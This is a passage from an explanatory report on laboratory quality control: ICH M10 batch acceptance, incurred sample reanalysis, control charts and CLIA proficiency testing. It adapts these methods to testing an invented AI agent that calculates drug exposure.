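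Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that even if the exclusion were dropped, language models would still have difficulty meeting the draft's other requirements. A company cannot prove that its test data are independent if it does not know what the supplier used for training. A language model's explanation of its answer may be invented afterwards, and its stated confidence is not a measured probability of being right. A tester can partly solve the first problem for the agent by simulating new datasets after the supplier has released the model. Instead of relying on the model's explanations and stated confidence, the company would have to use the record of the agent's steps and error rates it has measured itself.

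## Checking every batch with controls and repeating real samples

A validated method can still fail on a particular day, for example if a technician dilutes a solution wrongly. ICH's M10 guideline therefore sets rules for checking each batch with QC samples and for measuring some real samples twice.

### One batch, step by step

Suppose the laboratory that supplies the invented agent's data receives 60 plasma samples, six from each of ten people. M10 uses "analytical run" for everything that goes through the instrument in one sequence and "batch" for the samples that staff prepare together. The two are usually the same, so "batch" here refers to both.

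Technicians add the same amount of an internal standard to nearly every sample. The internal standard behaves like the drug during preparation and is ideally the same molecule with heavier atoms. If a sample loses a tenth of its drug during preparation, it also loses about a tenth of the internal standard, so the ratio between them barely changes. The blank is plasma with neither the drug nor the internal standard, and it shows whether anything else in plasma produces a signal. The zero sample is plasma with only the internal standard added, and it shows whether that substance interferes with the measurement.

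The laboratory next runs the calibration standards, which are plasma samples with known amounts of the drug at six or more concentrations. It fits a curve, often a straight line, to the instrument's responses to these standards and uses it to convert every other response to a concentration. It then checks the curve by converting the standards' responses back to concentrations. ICH expects at least three quarters of the standards, covering at least six concentrations, to come within 15% of their known values, or within 20% at the lowest concentration.

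In the example, the laboratory uses eight standards from 0.10 to 2.50 mg/L, and the lowest reads 0.125 mg/L, which is 25% too high. The laboratory drops it and refits the curve to the other seven. The next standard, at 0.20 mg/L, becomes the lower limit for this batch. A study sample taken 24 hours after the dose, at 0.18 mg/L, now falls below the range, so the laboratory must measure it again in another batch.

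The QC samples are also plasma with a known amount of the drug, but they are not used to fit the curve. A batch needs at least two at each of three concentrations, or 5% of the number of study samples in total if that is more. A batch of 60 study samples therefore needs six, and a batch of 200 needs ten. The low QC concentration is at most three times the quantitation limit, the middle one is at about 30% to 50% of the range, and the high one is at least 75% of the top standard.

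Technicians spread the QCs among the study samples so that if an instrument loses sensitivity over several hours, it will misread the later QCs. M10 also states that QCs should always bracket the study samples. Booth and colleagues report that participants in a 2019 workshop could not agree on what this sentence meant and asked ICH to delete it, but it is still in the final text.

The laboratory accepts the batch if at least two thirds of all QCs, and at least half of those at each level, are within 15% of their target values. The limit is 20% for methods that measure a drug by its binding to an antibody or similar reagent. Both invented batches below have four of six QCs within the limit.

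| QC level | Target value (mg/L) | Permitted range | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.213–0.287 | 0.26, 0.30 (fails) | 0.30 (fails), 0.31 (fails) |
| Middle | 1.00 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.97, 1.04 | 1.05, 1.08 |
| High | 2.00 | 1.70–2.30 | 2.08, 1.66 (fails) | 2.06, 2.12 |
| Decision | | | accept | reject |

Batch A passes because its two failures are at different levels, so half the QCs at each of those levels are still good. The rule is the same whether a failed QC reads too high or too low. Batch B fails because it has no good QC at the low level. Both low QCs read too high, so the laboratory has reason to distrust every low concentration in the batch. It has to prepare all 60 study samples again unless it has found a technical cause for the failure, in which case it may run the old preparations through the instrument again.

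The standards and the QCs should come from separately prepared stock solutions. Suppose a technician makes a stock solution 10% weaker than its label states. Standards made from it contain less drug than the laboratory believes, so every study sample reads 11% too high. QCs made from the same stock are also 10% too weak, so the two errors cancel and the QCs read exactly on target. QCs made from a second, correct stock would read 11% too high, which is within the 15% limit, but the laboratory could see the error.

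M10 allows a single stock if the laboratory has verified it. FDA's *M10 Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that the laboratory does this by preparing two stocks independently and showing that their responses differ by no more than 5%.

### How much the batch rule detects

Let p be the chance that a single QC misses its limit, and q = 1 − p the chance that it passes. With two QCs at each of three levels, the laboratory accepts a batch with no failures, with one failure, or with two failures at different levels. There are 15 ways to pick two QCs out of six, and in three of them both are at the same level, which leaves 12. If the QCs fail independently of one another,

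chance of acceptance = q⁶ + 6pq⁵ + 12p²q⁴

| Chance that each QC fails | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 1% |

A batch is thus accepted 85% of the time when each QC has a 20% chance of failing, and still 30% of the time when that chance is 50%. Only sizeable errors produce failure rates this high. If a method's results scatter with a coefficient of variation of 5% and average 10% too high, about 16% of its QCs fall outside the limit and 91% of its batches pass. The average error has to reach 15% before half the QCs fail.

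A stricter rule requiring all six QCs to pass would reject 26% of batches from a method whose QCs fail only 5% of the time, and every rejection uses up more of the study participants' blood samples. Adding QCs helps only with the worst batches. Using 12 instead of six lowers the chance of accepting a batch from 30% to 17% when QCs fail half the time, but raises it from 85% to 89% when they fail a fifth of the time, because the rule allows up to a third to fail.

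The figures also show why rerunning failed batches is restricted. A batch with a 30% chance of acceptance on each run would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in three independent runs.

### Control charts

Laboratories judge each batch without considering earlier ones, but a control chart shows the results for one QC level in chronological order, with lines at the long-run mean and at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. Clinical laboratories call it a Levey-Jennings chart, after Stanley Levey and E. R. Jennings, who brought the technique from factories in 1950.

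Suppose the middle QC has a mean of 1.00 mg/L and a standard deviation of 0.05, and seven successive batches give 1.01, 1.03, 1.02, 1.06, 1.06, 1.07 and 1.08. All seven are well within 15% of the target, so they pass M10's rule. On the chart, the last four are all more than one standard deviation above the mean. For a steady method, any given four results have about a 0.1% chance of all falling more than one standard deviation from the mean on the same side.

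In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues combined several such signals into a set of rules that many clinical laboratories still use.

| Signal | Typical cause | Chance in a steady method |
|---|---|---|
| One result more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | a gross error | 0.3% |
| Two in a row more than 2 standard deviations away, on the same side | a sudden shift | 0.1% |
| One result more than 2 above and another more than 2 below, in the same batch | increased scatter | 0.1% |
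| Four in a row more than 1 standard deviation away, on the same side | a smaller shift or drift | 0.1% |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the mean | slow drift | 0.2% |

A single result more than two standard deviations from the mean is only a warning to check the other rules. In a batch of six QCs, a sound method produces at least one such result 24% of the time.

Some of these rules also work within one batch if the laboratory expresses each QC result in standard deviations from that QC's own mean. For the method with 5% scatter that reads 10% too high, the M10 criteria reject 9% of batches. The rule of four in a row, applied to the same six QCs, flags 66% of that method's batches and only 0.3% of batches from a sound method.

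However, a chart detects only departures from the laboratory's past results. If the method already read 10% too high when the laboratory calculated the mean, later results with the same error will look normal. The laboratory should also compare the mean with the amount of drug it put into the QC.

M10 pools evidence across batches in one place, where it has the laboratory report the mean and scatter of the QCs over all accepted batches and investigate if either misses the 15% criterion. In trials that compare two versions of a medicine, such a failure can lead to rejection of the data. Participants in the 2019 workshop wanted ICH to remove this passage, arguing that each batch had already passed by itself. The calculations above are a good reason to keep it, since a faulty method can pass many batches one by one. The overall limit is still loose enough that a method that always reads 10%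 too high meets it.

### Known-answer datasets in the agent's batches

The company using the invented agent could divide its 1,000 monthly datasets into 20 batches of 50 and add six known-answer datasets to each. Two would be easy, with an injected dose and all six samples. Two would be ordinary, for example with a tablet dose, one missing sample and times in minutes. The last two would be near the edge of what the protocol covers, just as the low QC is near the quantitation limit. They might combine a long half-life, a column of metabolite concentrations and several entries below the limit.

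M10's tolerance for failures would be far too high here, because a chemical QC that misses the limit usually misses it narrowly, whereas an agent that fails a dataset may have left out 30% of the exposure. If the company accepts a batch only when all six AUCs are within 2% of their target values, 94% of batches will pass when the agent's error rate on these datasets is 1%, 74% when it is 5%, and 26% when it is 20%.

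Six datasets per batch are still too few to detect a moderate decline quickly, but the company can count failures over the month. An agent with an error rate of 1% will fail about one of the 120 known-answer datasets. If the company investigates whenever there are five or more failures in a month, it will investigate this agent needlessly in 0.7% of months. It will detect an agent with an error rate of 5% in 72% of months. A chart of the AUCs would be less useful, because most would be exactly on target until one was badly wrong.

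The word "batch" also fits an agent's runs less well than it fits chemical samples. Samples in a chemical batch share reagents, a calibration curve and a few hours on one instrument, so a failed QC sample is evidence that the other results in the batch may be wrong too. An agent's runs share a model version, a prompt, software libraries and perhaps a laboratory file format, so the company should start a new batch whenever it knows that one of these has changed. But a mistake caused by the random choice of words in one session affects only that session, and known-answer datasets elsewhere in the batch will not reveal it.

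Runs influence one another if the agent works through many files in a single session. Chemists have a similar problem with carry-over, when traces of one sample remain in the instrument and add to the next sample's signal. They test for it by measuring a blank straight after the highest standard, and M10 limits the blank's signal to 20% of the drug's signal at the quantitation limit. A tester could place a file with a 10 mg dose directly after one with a 100 mg dose and check whether the agent still uses the old dose when it calculates clearance. Starting a fresh session for every file would avoid the problem.

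Runs also depend on each other when one reuses another's intermediate results. In training slides for M10, ICH (2024) describes two batches that went through the instrument in one sequence. The first batch failed because both QCs at one level were wrong. All QCs in the second batch passed, but its calibration standards were in the first, so the laboratory could not use either batch. Similarly, if the agent writes a table of unit conversions while working on a batch that later fails, other batches should not rely on that table.

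### How far a passed control extends

A QC sample supports the results around it because it contains the same drug, in the same kind of plasma, and goes through the same steps. Under M10, a laboratory that measures two drugs in the same tube therefore needs a separate calibration curve and a separate decision for each, and one drug can pass while the other fails. If technicians have to dilute study samples that are too concentrated, they dilute extra QCs the same way, and the results from those QCs determine only whether the diluted samples are accepted.

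By this standard, a correct AUC on a known-answer dataset is weak evidence that the agent's half-life for the same file is correct, and weaker evidence about its results on a different kind of file. Suppose tablet files make up a fifth of the work, and a software update makes the agent misread half of them. A tenth of all results are then wrong. A batch has a 25% chance of passing if two of its six known-answer datasets are tablet files, but will always pass if all six are injection files. As in validation, the company therefore needs separate counts for each kind of file and each reported quantity.

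Under M10, at least two QC levels should also fall within the range of concentrations in the study samples. If the study samples unexpectedly cluster at one end of the calibration range, the laboratory should stop the analysis and adjust the range or the QCs. Workshop participants objected that this could delay dose increases in a trial. The equivalent for the agent is to check each month whether the mix of known-answer datasets still matches the mix of real ones.

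The internal standard allows a more direct comparison because it is in both the study samples and the controls. In one of ICH's training examples, the internal standard's average signal was 36% lower in the study samples than in the standards and QCs. The signal varied little within each group, so a check on scatter alone would have missed the difference. ICH's slides present it as a major problem that the laboratory has to resolve before anyone uses the data. In an example without a problem, the difference was 3.6%.

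An agent's log can support a similar comparison. For every dataset, known-answer or real, a script can record how many points the agent excluded, how many times its code failed and what share of the AUC came from the tail. If the agent excludes a point in 2% of known-answer datasets but 30% of real ones, the known-answer datasets are probably too clean, and passing them is weak evidence that the agent analyzes real data correctly. This comparison doesn't require correct answers for the real datasets.

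### Why laboratories measure real samples twice

Even well-made QCs differ from the blood of someone who has taken the drug. In that person's plasma, the drug may bind to proteins differently, other medicines may interfere, or the sample may be poorly mixed. QCs also lack the drug's metabolites, some of which can change back into the drug in the tube. The FDA advises laboratories to stop such changes during collection, storage and preparation, and notes that an unstable drug can cause repeat measurements to differ.

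A method for measuring busulfan shows how much more patients' samples can vary than QCs. Doctors give this chemotherapy drug to children before a stem cell transplant and adjust later doses to the child's AUC. In *Development and Validation of a Novel LC-MS/MS Method for a TDM-Guided Personalization* (2023), Cafaro, Pigliasco and colleagues measured QCs and patients' samples three times each in three sessions. The QCs varied by less than 15%, which was acceptable, but the patients' samples varied by 10% to 40%, with a mean of 17%. After the researchers used more solvent in the preparation, the variation in patients' samples fell to 4%.

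The researchers had only 12 patients. They do not explain the cause, but the remedy suggests that the original preparation was at fault. They calculated the AUC as in the running example, with the linear trapezoidal rule and an estimate for the tail, so errors in the concentrations would have carried over into the doses. If they had checked only the QCs, they would have had no reason to change the method.

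Laboratories use incurred sample reanalysis (ISR) to look for such problems during a study. Incurred samples come from people or animals that have received the drug. The practice goes back to a May 2006 workshop of the American Association of Pharmaceutical Scientists and the FDA, where participants suggested testing reproducibility on real samples in addition to the usual validation. According to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, the workshop's report called ISR a necessity but left scientists to decide how to compare the results. A second workshop, which reported in June 2009, sought a consensus, and regulators in Europe, Canada and the United States later adopted ISR.

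Under M10, a laboratory repeats 10% of the first 1,000 study samples and 5% of the rest, not counting samples from people on a placebo. A trial with 5,000 eligible samples therefore needs 100 + 200 = 300 repeats. The laboratory chooses the people as randomly as possible, but it takes samples near the peak concentration and from the later decline to cover high and low values. It measures these samples again on a different day, in a separate batch, with the same method.

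ISR compares the two results with their mean:

difference = 100% × (repeat value − first value) / mean of the two

If a sample first gave 1.34 mg/L and then gives 1.55, the difference is 0.21 mg/L, or 14.5% of the mean of the two values. For a sample that gave 0.60 and then 0.76, it is 23.5%. At least two thirds of the pairs must differ by no more than 20%, or 30% for methods based on antibodies and similar reagents. The laboratory keeps the first value whether or not the pair is within the limit. Under M10, laboratories do not have to investigate single pairs that differ greatly, but they should watch for patterns, such as failures in all the samples from one person.

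ISR cannot detect an error that both measurements share. If a weak stock solution makes both values 11% too high, they will still agree. Metabolites that turn back into the drug during storage may cause a visible difference, because more of them will have changed by the second measurement. But if they all change within minutes of sampling, both results will show the same wrong concentration.

### How many samples to repeat

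ISR results depend on a method's precision. If single measurements have a coefficient of variation c, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about √2 × c. If errors are normally distributed, the share of pairs that differ by no more than 20% is as follows.

| Coefficient of variation | Pairs within 20% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 12% | 76% |
| 15% | 65% |

A method with a coefficient of variation of 15% just meets M10's limit for precision, but only 65% of its pairs would agree, slightly less than ISR requires, so more repeats would make it more likely to fail. Simulations in *Analysis of Imprecision in Incurred Sample Reanalysis for Small Molecules* (2014) showed the same pattern. For methods with a coefficient of variation of up to 10%, about 50 repeats were enough for a 99% chance of passing. At around 12%, a similar chance required 80 to 160 repeats,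 and near the upper limit no number of repeats was enough.

Repeating a fixed percentage of samples makes the test stricter in large studies than in small ones. *Incurred Sample Reanalysis* (Rudzki, Biecek and Kaza, 2019) compares the test to drawing green and red balls from an urn, where confidence in the result depends mainly on how many balls one draws and very little on how many the urn holds. Suppose only half of all samples would give matching results. A study with 100 samples repeats ten and needs seven matches, so it would pass 16% of the time. A study with 1,000 samples repeats 100 and would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

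Rudzki and colleagues proposed repeating 30 samples in every study. With that number, a method that reproduces half of its results would pass at most 5% of the time, and one that reproduces three quarters would pass at least 80%. They add that statistics alone cannot determine the number, because the repeats must also cover different people, batches and storage times. The 2019 workshop suggested repeating 10% of samples, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 100, but ICH kept its percentages and set no upper limit on the number of samples.

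Methods in use can do much better than the rule requires. In *Phase 1 Pharmacokinetic Study of AZD5718 in Healthy Volunteers*, 73 of 74 repeats for one drug and 34 of 36 for another were within 20%. Published trials may well overstate the usual performance, since a study with failed ISR is less likely to be published.

### Repeating the agent's analyses

The simplest way to apply ISR is to give some of the real datasets to the same agent again, in a fresh session without access to its earlier work. This measures repeatability on real files instead of simulated ones. Since the data are not used up, the company could repeat all 1,000 analyses. Repeating them would reveal mistakes that the agent makes only sometimes, but an agent that always leaves out the tail would get 14 both times.

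A different model or a human specialist can expose some of these constant errors. A closer counterpart in M10 is cross validation, which applies when data in one study come from two methods or two laboratories. Both measure the same QCs and, if available, at least 30 study samples. The analyst can then use a Bland-Altman plot, which shows the difference between each pair of results against their mean and makes a constant gap between the methods easy to see. The plot does not show which method is right, so for the agent, a specialist would have to examine the disputed datasets.

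Two models can also make the same mistake, because they may have learned from similar texts or may misread an ambiguous sentence in the analysis plan the same way. Suppose 20 of the month's 1,000 AUCs are wrong and the company gives a random 100 datasets to a second analyst. If that analyst never repeats the agent's errors, the chance of finding none of the 20 is about 12%. If the second analyst is a model that repeats half of them, the chance is 36%. The company can estimate this overlap by giving the known-answer datasets to both models and counting how often they return the same wrong AUC. A specialist who doesn't see the agent's answer first is less likely to repeat its errors.

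The ISR pass rule would be much too weak for these comparisons, because it would accept a month in which a third of the AUCs changed by more than 20%. The company can instead examine every difference above 2%, the limit in its validation protocol, and will often find the cause in the agent's log. For instance, if two analyses used different points to calculate the slope, the company can specify the points in the plan. If 100 randomly chosen datasets produce no disagreements, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below 3%.

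The company should choose these datasets before anyone looks at the results. In trials that compare two versions of a medicine, M10 forbids laboratories from remeasuring a sample only because its concentration does not fit the expected curve, since this could bias the study. The same practice is easy with an agent. If a scientist reruns it whenever an AUC looks odd and keeps the more plausible answer, the reported exposures will drift towards what the scientist expected.

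### Silent trials

Before relying on an AI system, an organisation can run it on live work and keep its output from the people who make the decisions. In medicine this is called a silent trial. Clinicians treat patients as usual while researchers record the system's output. Unlike validation on old data, a silent trial shows whether the necessary files arrive on time, whether the system can read them and whether today's patients differ from those in the old data.

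*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates silent trials of AI models that analyse tissue images. At set intervals, the software searches a hospital's records for new cases and sends each suitable image to the model. It stores the result with a record of every step, including failures, and outside information that arrives later can be added to that record. Three institutions have used STEP with EAGLE, a model that predicts from ordinary stained tissue whether a lung cancer has an EGFR mutation. A later genetic test could show whether the prediction was correct for many of those patients, so a silent trial of EAGLE can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

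Before submitting an image, STEP computes a digital fingerprint from the image's identifier and location and the model's name and version. STEP skips any combination that has already gone through. Staff can retry failed runs, but STEP handles these separately. These rules make it harder to run a case repeatedly and keep the preferred answer. The fingerprint would stay the same if a supplier changed the model without changing its version name, so a company that rents its model would still need known-answer datasets during the trial.

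Campanella and colleagues give no figures for accuracy or failure rates, and they say the three deployments mainly show that the software works in different hospitals. They cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, but to their knowledge only one, their own trial of EAGLE, concerned a model for this kind of tissue image.

The invented company could run its agent for a month while specialists continue to calculate the exposures that the trials use. No later test would reveal the true AUCs, so the comparison would show only where the agent and the specialists disagree, and someone would have to work out which was wrong. The company would still get 1,000 comparisons on real data, and the agent's errors wouldn't affect any trial. It would also learn how often specialists make mistakes.

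## Running external proficiency rounds

Laboratories often buy their QC samples from the company that makes the test. If that company has calibrated the test wrongly, the same error can carry over into the QC target values. Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behind the scenes of EQA* that internal controls cannot detect such an error. An external round can detect it, provided the organiser gets its target values from a source other than that company.

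### One chemistry round, from shipment to score

As of January 2020, about 36,000 US laboratories had to enrol in an approved PT programme, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Only a nonprofit organisation or a state may run such a programme.

Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a routine chemistry programme must hold at least three events a year, at roughly equal intervals, and send at least five samples of serum, plasma or blood for each. Over the year, the concentrations in these samples must cover the range doctors would expect to see in patients. The laboratory measures the samples as it would a patient's and returns the results by a deadline.

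A laboratory that skips a testing event or misses its deadline scores zero for that event, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*. Regulators may make an exception if the laboratory had suspended patient testing, reported the suspension in time and took part in the previous two events.

The programme then compares each result with its target value. For glucose, the acceptance limit is 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger. The two are equal at 75 mg/dL, so the fixed limit applies below that concentration. Here are one laboratory's results in an invented event:

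| Sample | Target value (mg/dL) | Permitted range | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 44.0–56.0 | 55 | pass |
| 2 | 90 | 82.8–97.2 | 96 | pass |
| 3 | 130 | 119.6–140.4 | 139 | pass |
| 4 | 210 | 193.2–226.8 | 228 | miss |
| 5 | 320 | 294.4–345.6 | 341 | pass |

Four of the five results pass, so the laboratory scores 80%, just enough to pass. But it read every sample too high, by almost 8% on average. This pattern doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how many results miss the limit.

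For most analytes, a score below 80% is unsatisfactory, which means two or more misses in five samples. A laboratory's performance is unsuccessful, and can lead to penalties, if it scores unsatisfactorily on the same analyte in two consecutive events or in two out of three. The same definitions apply to its overall score in routine chemistry.

ABO blood typing requires a score of 100%, because a transfusion of the wrong type can kill the patient. One wrong answer in five is therefore unsatisfactory. The 2022 rule also raised the passing score for detecting unexpected antibodies before a transfusion from 80% to 100%.

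When a programme cannot establish the correct answer for a sample, CMS has it give every laboratory credit for that sample. A laboratory can then get one of the other four samples wrong and still score 80%.

### The limits in force since January 2025

Under the previous limit of 10%, the laboratory in the example would have scored 100%, because any result up to 231 mg/dL would have passed for sample 4. Miller, in *Get ready for proficiency testing changes*, calls the 2022 rule the first major update of the PT requirements since 1992. It took effect in July 2024, and programmes began to apply it in January 2025. Comparisons by two PT organisers, WSLH (2024) and the College of American Pathologists (2024), include these changes:

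| Analyte | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 10% or 6 mg/dL | 8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | 15% or 0.3 mg/dL | 10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
| Potassium | 0.5 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
| Magnesium | 25% | 15% |
| Uric acid | 17% | 10% |
| Haemoglobin | 7% | 4% |

For a potassium sample with a target value of 4.4 mmol/L, results from 4.1 to 4.7 now pass, whereas the old limit allowed results from 3.9 to 4.9.

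The rule also added 29 analytes and removed five. The additions include troponin, used to diagnose heart attacks, and haemoglobin A1c, used to monitor diabetes. CMS started with 199 candidates that at least three programmes already offered. It cut the list to 73, mainly by dropping tests that US laboratories ran fewer than 500,000 times a year, then to 34 based on medical importance, and finally to 29 based on cost and feasibility. CMS left out vitamin D because laboratories' methods were not standardised enough to support proficiency testing.

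To choose the limits, CMS started from biological variation, which is how much an analyte naturally varies within one person and between people. It then asked PT programmes to apply several possible limits to two years of past results, and looked for limits that about 1% to 2% of results would fall outside. For 19 of the 53 analytes with data on biological variation, CMS set a looser limit than those data supported, because current methods could not have met a stricter one.

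The limit for haemoglobin A1c was the most contested. CMS proposed 10%, but many commenters asked for 6% or even 5% because they feared manufacturers would let accuracy decline. After new simulations, CMS settled on 8%. The College of American Pathologists now grades these results twice, at 8% for CLIA and at 6% for its own accreditation.

### Where the target value comes from

Buchta and colleagues list four sources of target values: a reference method, the consensus of all participants, the consensus of those who use the same method, and a panel of experts.

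Under CLIA, a programme can grade a sample only if at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, agree on the result. The programme selects the referees for their good record, and it must try both groups before leaving a sample ungraded. For ABO typing, the thresholds are 100% of the referees or 95% of all participants.

A numerical result also needs a target value. If the programme uses the participants' average, it first removes any result more than three standard deviations away. This rule works badly in small groups. If nine laboratories report 100 mg/dL and one reports 200, the mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 31.6. The 200 is only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so it stays in. The target value is then 110, and if results must fall within 8% of it, all ten laboratories fail.

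The three-standard-deviation rule can never exclude a result from a group of ten, because no result in a group that size can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the group's mean. The median, 100, would have been a better target value here. Commenters asked CMS to allow more robust methods, especially for groups of five to 20, but CMS kept the rule.

For most analytes, programmes compare each laboratory's result with the average of its peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents. If the group has fewer than ten members, they normally use the average of all participants. CMS does not let programmes form peer groups by reagent lot, because users of a bad lot would then be compared only with one another and would all pass.

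### Z-scores

Many schemes outside CLIA report a z-score instead of a pass or a miss:

z = (result − target value) / σ

Here σ is either a standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable or the spread of the participants' results. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one above 3 or below −3 requires action, and anything in between is a warning.

If σ is 4% of the target value, the five glucose results above have z-scores of 2.5, 1.7, 1.7, 2.1 and 1.6. None reaches 3, but their mean is 1.9. If the errors were random and had a standard deviation of σ, the mean of five z-scores would have a standard deviation of 0.45, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The laboratory should check its calibration, even though it passed the event.

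Z-scores do not depend on the concentration in the sample, so organisers can plot them over many rounds. Buchta and colleagues recommend such plots for spotting a constant error or growing scatter.

CMS nevertheless prefers fixed limits. When σ comes from the participants' own results, the limit changes by chance from one event to the next, and laboratories with very precise instruments face a stricter limit than others. Fixed limits are also the same in every programme, so a laboratory cannot get a more lenient limit by switching programmes.

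### Commutability and the fresh serum comparison

Organisers rely on peer groups largely because most PT samples are not ordinary serum. Manufacturers turn large batches of donated plasma into serum, purify it and add concentrated substances, some from non-human sources, to reach the required concentrations. Two instruments that give the same result on a patient's blood may give different results on this material. If a laboratory's result is 15 mg/dL too high, beyond what random error would explain, the laboratory cannot tell how much of the gap comes from its calibration and how much from the sample. Grading within a peer group avoids this problem if the material affects all members equally.

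However, grading against a peer group's mean hides any error that the whole group shares. To see how large such errors were, the College of American Pathologists sent out a sample, C-02, that was close to a patient's serum. It collected blood from donors, froze the serum within about eight hours, and later pooled it without additives. More than 7,000 laboratories subscribed to its chemistry surveys. The college graded each C-02 result against the peer group's mean and, for 16 analytes, also against a reference value, but only the peer-group grade counted for regulators.

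The reference value for sodium was 140.7 mmol/L, and results had to be within 4 mmol/L of it to be acceptable. Three peer groups had means about 5 to 6 mmol/L too high, and 48%, 88% and 76% of their members were outside the limit when graded against the reference value. A laboratory that matched the mean of one of these groups would have received a perfect peer-group grade despite an error larger than the limit. For albumin, 77% of the laboratories using one instrument were outside the limit.

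For eight of the 16 analytes, including glucose and potassium, every peer group's mean was within 10% of the reference value. For creatinine, 17 of 42 groups had means more than 10% off. A flat 10% threshold is too loose for sodium, though, because the 6 mmol/L error is only about 4% of the reference value but still exceeds the acceptance limit.

The survey dates from the early 2000s, so its figures are weak evidence about today's instruments, but the weakness in peer-group grading remains. The college also noted that laboratories often cannot correct a shared error themselves, because one manufacturer supplies the instrument, the reagents and the calibrators. A company that rents an AI model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

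### What five samples can detect

Let p be the chance that a laboratory misses the limit on any one sample, and q = 1 − p. If the samples are independent,

chance of passing an event = q⁵ + 5pq⁴

If f is the chance of failing an event, the chance of failing at least two of three events is

3f²(1 − f) + f³

| Chance of a miss on each sample | Passes one event | Unsuccessful within three events |
|---|---|---|
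| 2% | 99.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 92% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 17% |
| 30% | 53% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% | 91% |

A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong passes a single event 74% of the time. Its chance of an unsuccessful rating is 17% within one year and 37% within two. The scheme reliably finds only laboratories that get about half of their samples wrong.

The five results are often not independent, because one bad calibration can spoil them all. A laboratory that has a bad calibration on one day in five and is otherwise accurate passes 80% of events and has a 10% chance of an unsuccessful rating within three events.

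Errors can also fall between testing events. The current rules cover the INR, the clotting measure in the Pennsylvania warfarin case, with an acceptance limit of 15%. Laboratories that report both clotting time and INR to doctors should submit the INR to the programme, so that an event can test the calculation that went wrong in that case. But with three events a year, an error that lasts seven weeks has only about a 40% chance of coinciding with one.

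The limits also allow errors that matter to patients. A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL is a common threshold for diagnosing diabetes, and a laboratory that always reads 8% too high would report 126 for someone whose true value is 117. Buchta and colleagues cite evidence that a constant error of 2% doubles the number of false positives in screening with haemoglobin A1c or cholesterol. CLIA's limits are 8% for haemoglobin A1c and 10% for cholesterol.

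A precise method can have a sizeable constant error and still never produce a result outside the limit. In the College of American Pathologists' comparison, one peer group's cortisol results averaged about 2 µg/dL too high with a standard deviation of 1.8, and 23% of its members were outside the limit of about 4 µg/dL. Another group averaged 2 µg/dL too low, but its standard deviation was only 0.5, and none of its members were outside the limit.

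Some laboratories have used the CLIA limits to decide whether their QC results are acceptable or whether a new method is accurate enough. CMS warns against this, saying the limits are meant to identify laboratories with unacceptable accuracy and are unsuitable as performance goals. The warning is supported by how CMS chose the limits. Because 98% or 99% of existing results already met them, they mostly reflect what laboratories can do now, which may be less than patients need.

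### Rounds that send files instead of samples

An external round can also test software separately from laboratory work. In clinical genetic sequencing, an instrument reads short stretches of a patient's DNA, and software compares them with a reference sequence to find mutations. An organiser can add known mutations to a sequence file and send the same file to many laboratories. The file can include mutations too rare to find in donated samples. The round tests the software and the people who interpret its output, but not the instrument or the preparation of the DNA.

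Commutability is also a problem here, because software tuned to one instrument may do badly on a file from another. The organiser can avoid this by planting the mutations in a file the laboratory itself produced, but must then make a separate test for each participant.

Old rounds can also provide test material for AI. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 177 microscope images from the Taiwan Society of Laboratory Medicine's past rounds. The images showed blood cells (78), urine sediment (50) and parasites (49), and an expert committee had already agreed on the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 78.5% correct on open questions. Its accuracy was 92.0% for urine, 75.5% for parasites and 64.1% for blood cells. Licensed technologists scored close to 100%.

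Under CLIA's scoring, with five images per event, Gemini would have passed about 95% of urine events and 41% of blood-cell events. The urine result again shows how lenient the scoring is, since Gemini would have passed nearly every event even though it got about one urine image in 12 wrong.

The researchers ran these tests between October and December 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The study is more useful for designing rounds. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.2% when it had to choose from a list of 20 options. This suggests that a round should test the complete AI pipeline, including the prompt the participant uses in practice, rather than the model alone.

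The rules also need to specify how many attempts count. Asking the models to reconsider raised their accuracy on urine images by an average of 7.6 percentage points but made no difference for parasites. The researchers tried each prompt only once per image, so they could not measure repeatability. They also marked the relevant cell or organism with an arrow, so the models did not have to find it, and they acknowledge that PT images may include too many textbook cases.

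The ADLM report that recommends external programmes for AI also calls for independent validation. It calls for stricter oversight of systems that influence diagnosis or treatment than of those used for tasks such as scheduling. It recommends that hospitals build on laboratories' existing quality systems instead of inventing new ones. It also argues that AI needs harmonised laboratory data to work consistently across hospitals.

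Proficiency testing needs similar agreement about the task. CMS left out vitamin D because the methods for measuring it differed too much, and many AI tasks have the same problem. Calculating an AUC under a written plan is well suited to a proficiency round, but ranking hospitals for a clinical trial is not, at least until specialists agree on what makes a ranking correct.

### A round for agents that calculate drug exposure

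Companies with agents like the one in the running example could join a round run by a professional society or a university with no stake in any of the models. The organizer's specialists would simulate the datasets and calculate the target values with two independently written conventional programs. They would also have to send every participant the same analysis plan, since the linear and logarithmic trapezoid rules can give results that differ by 5% on the same data.

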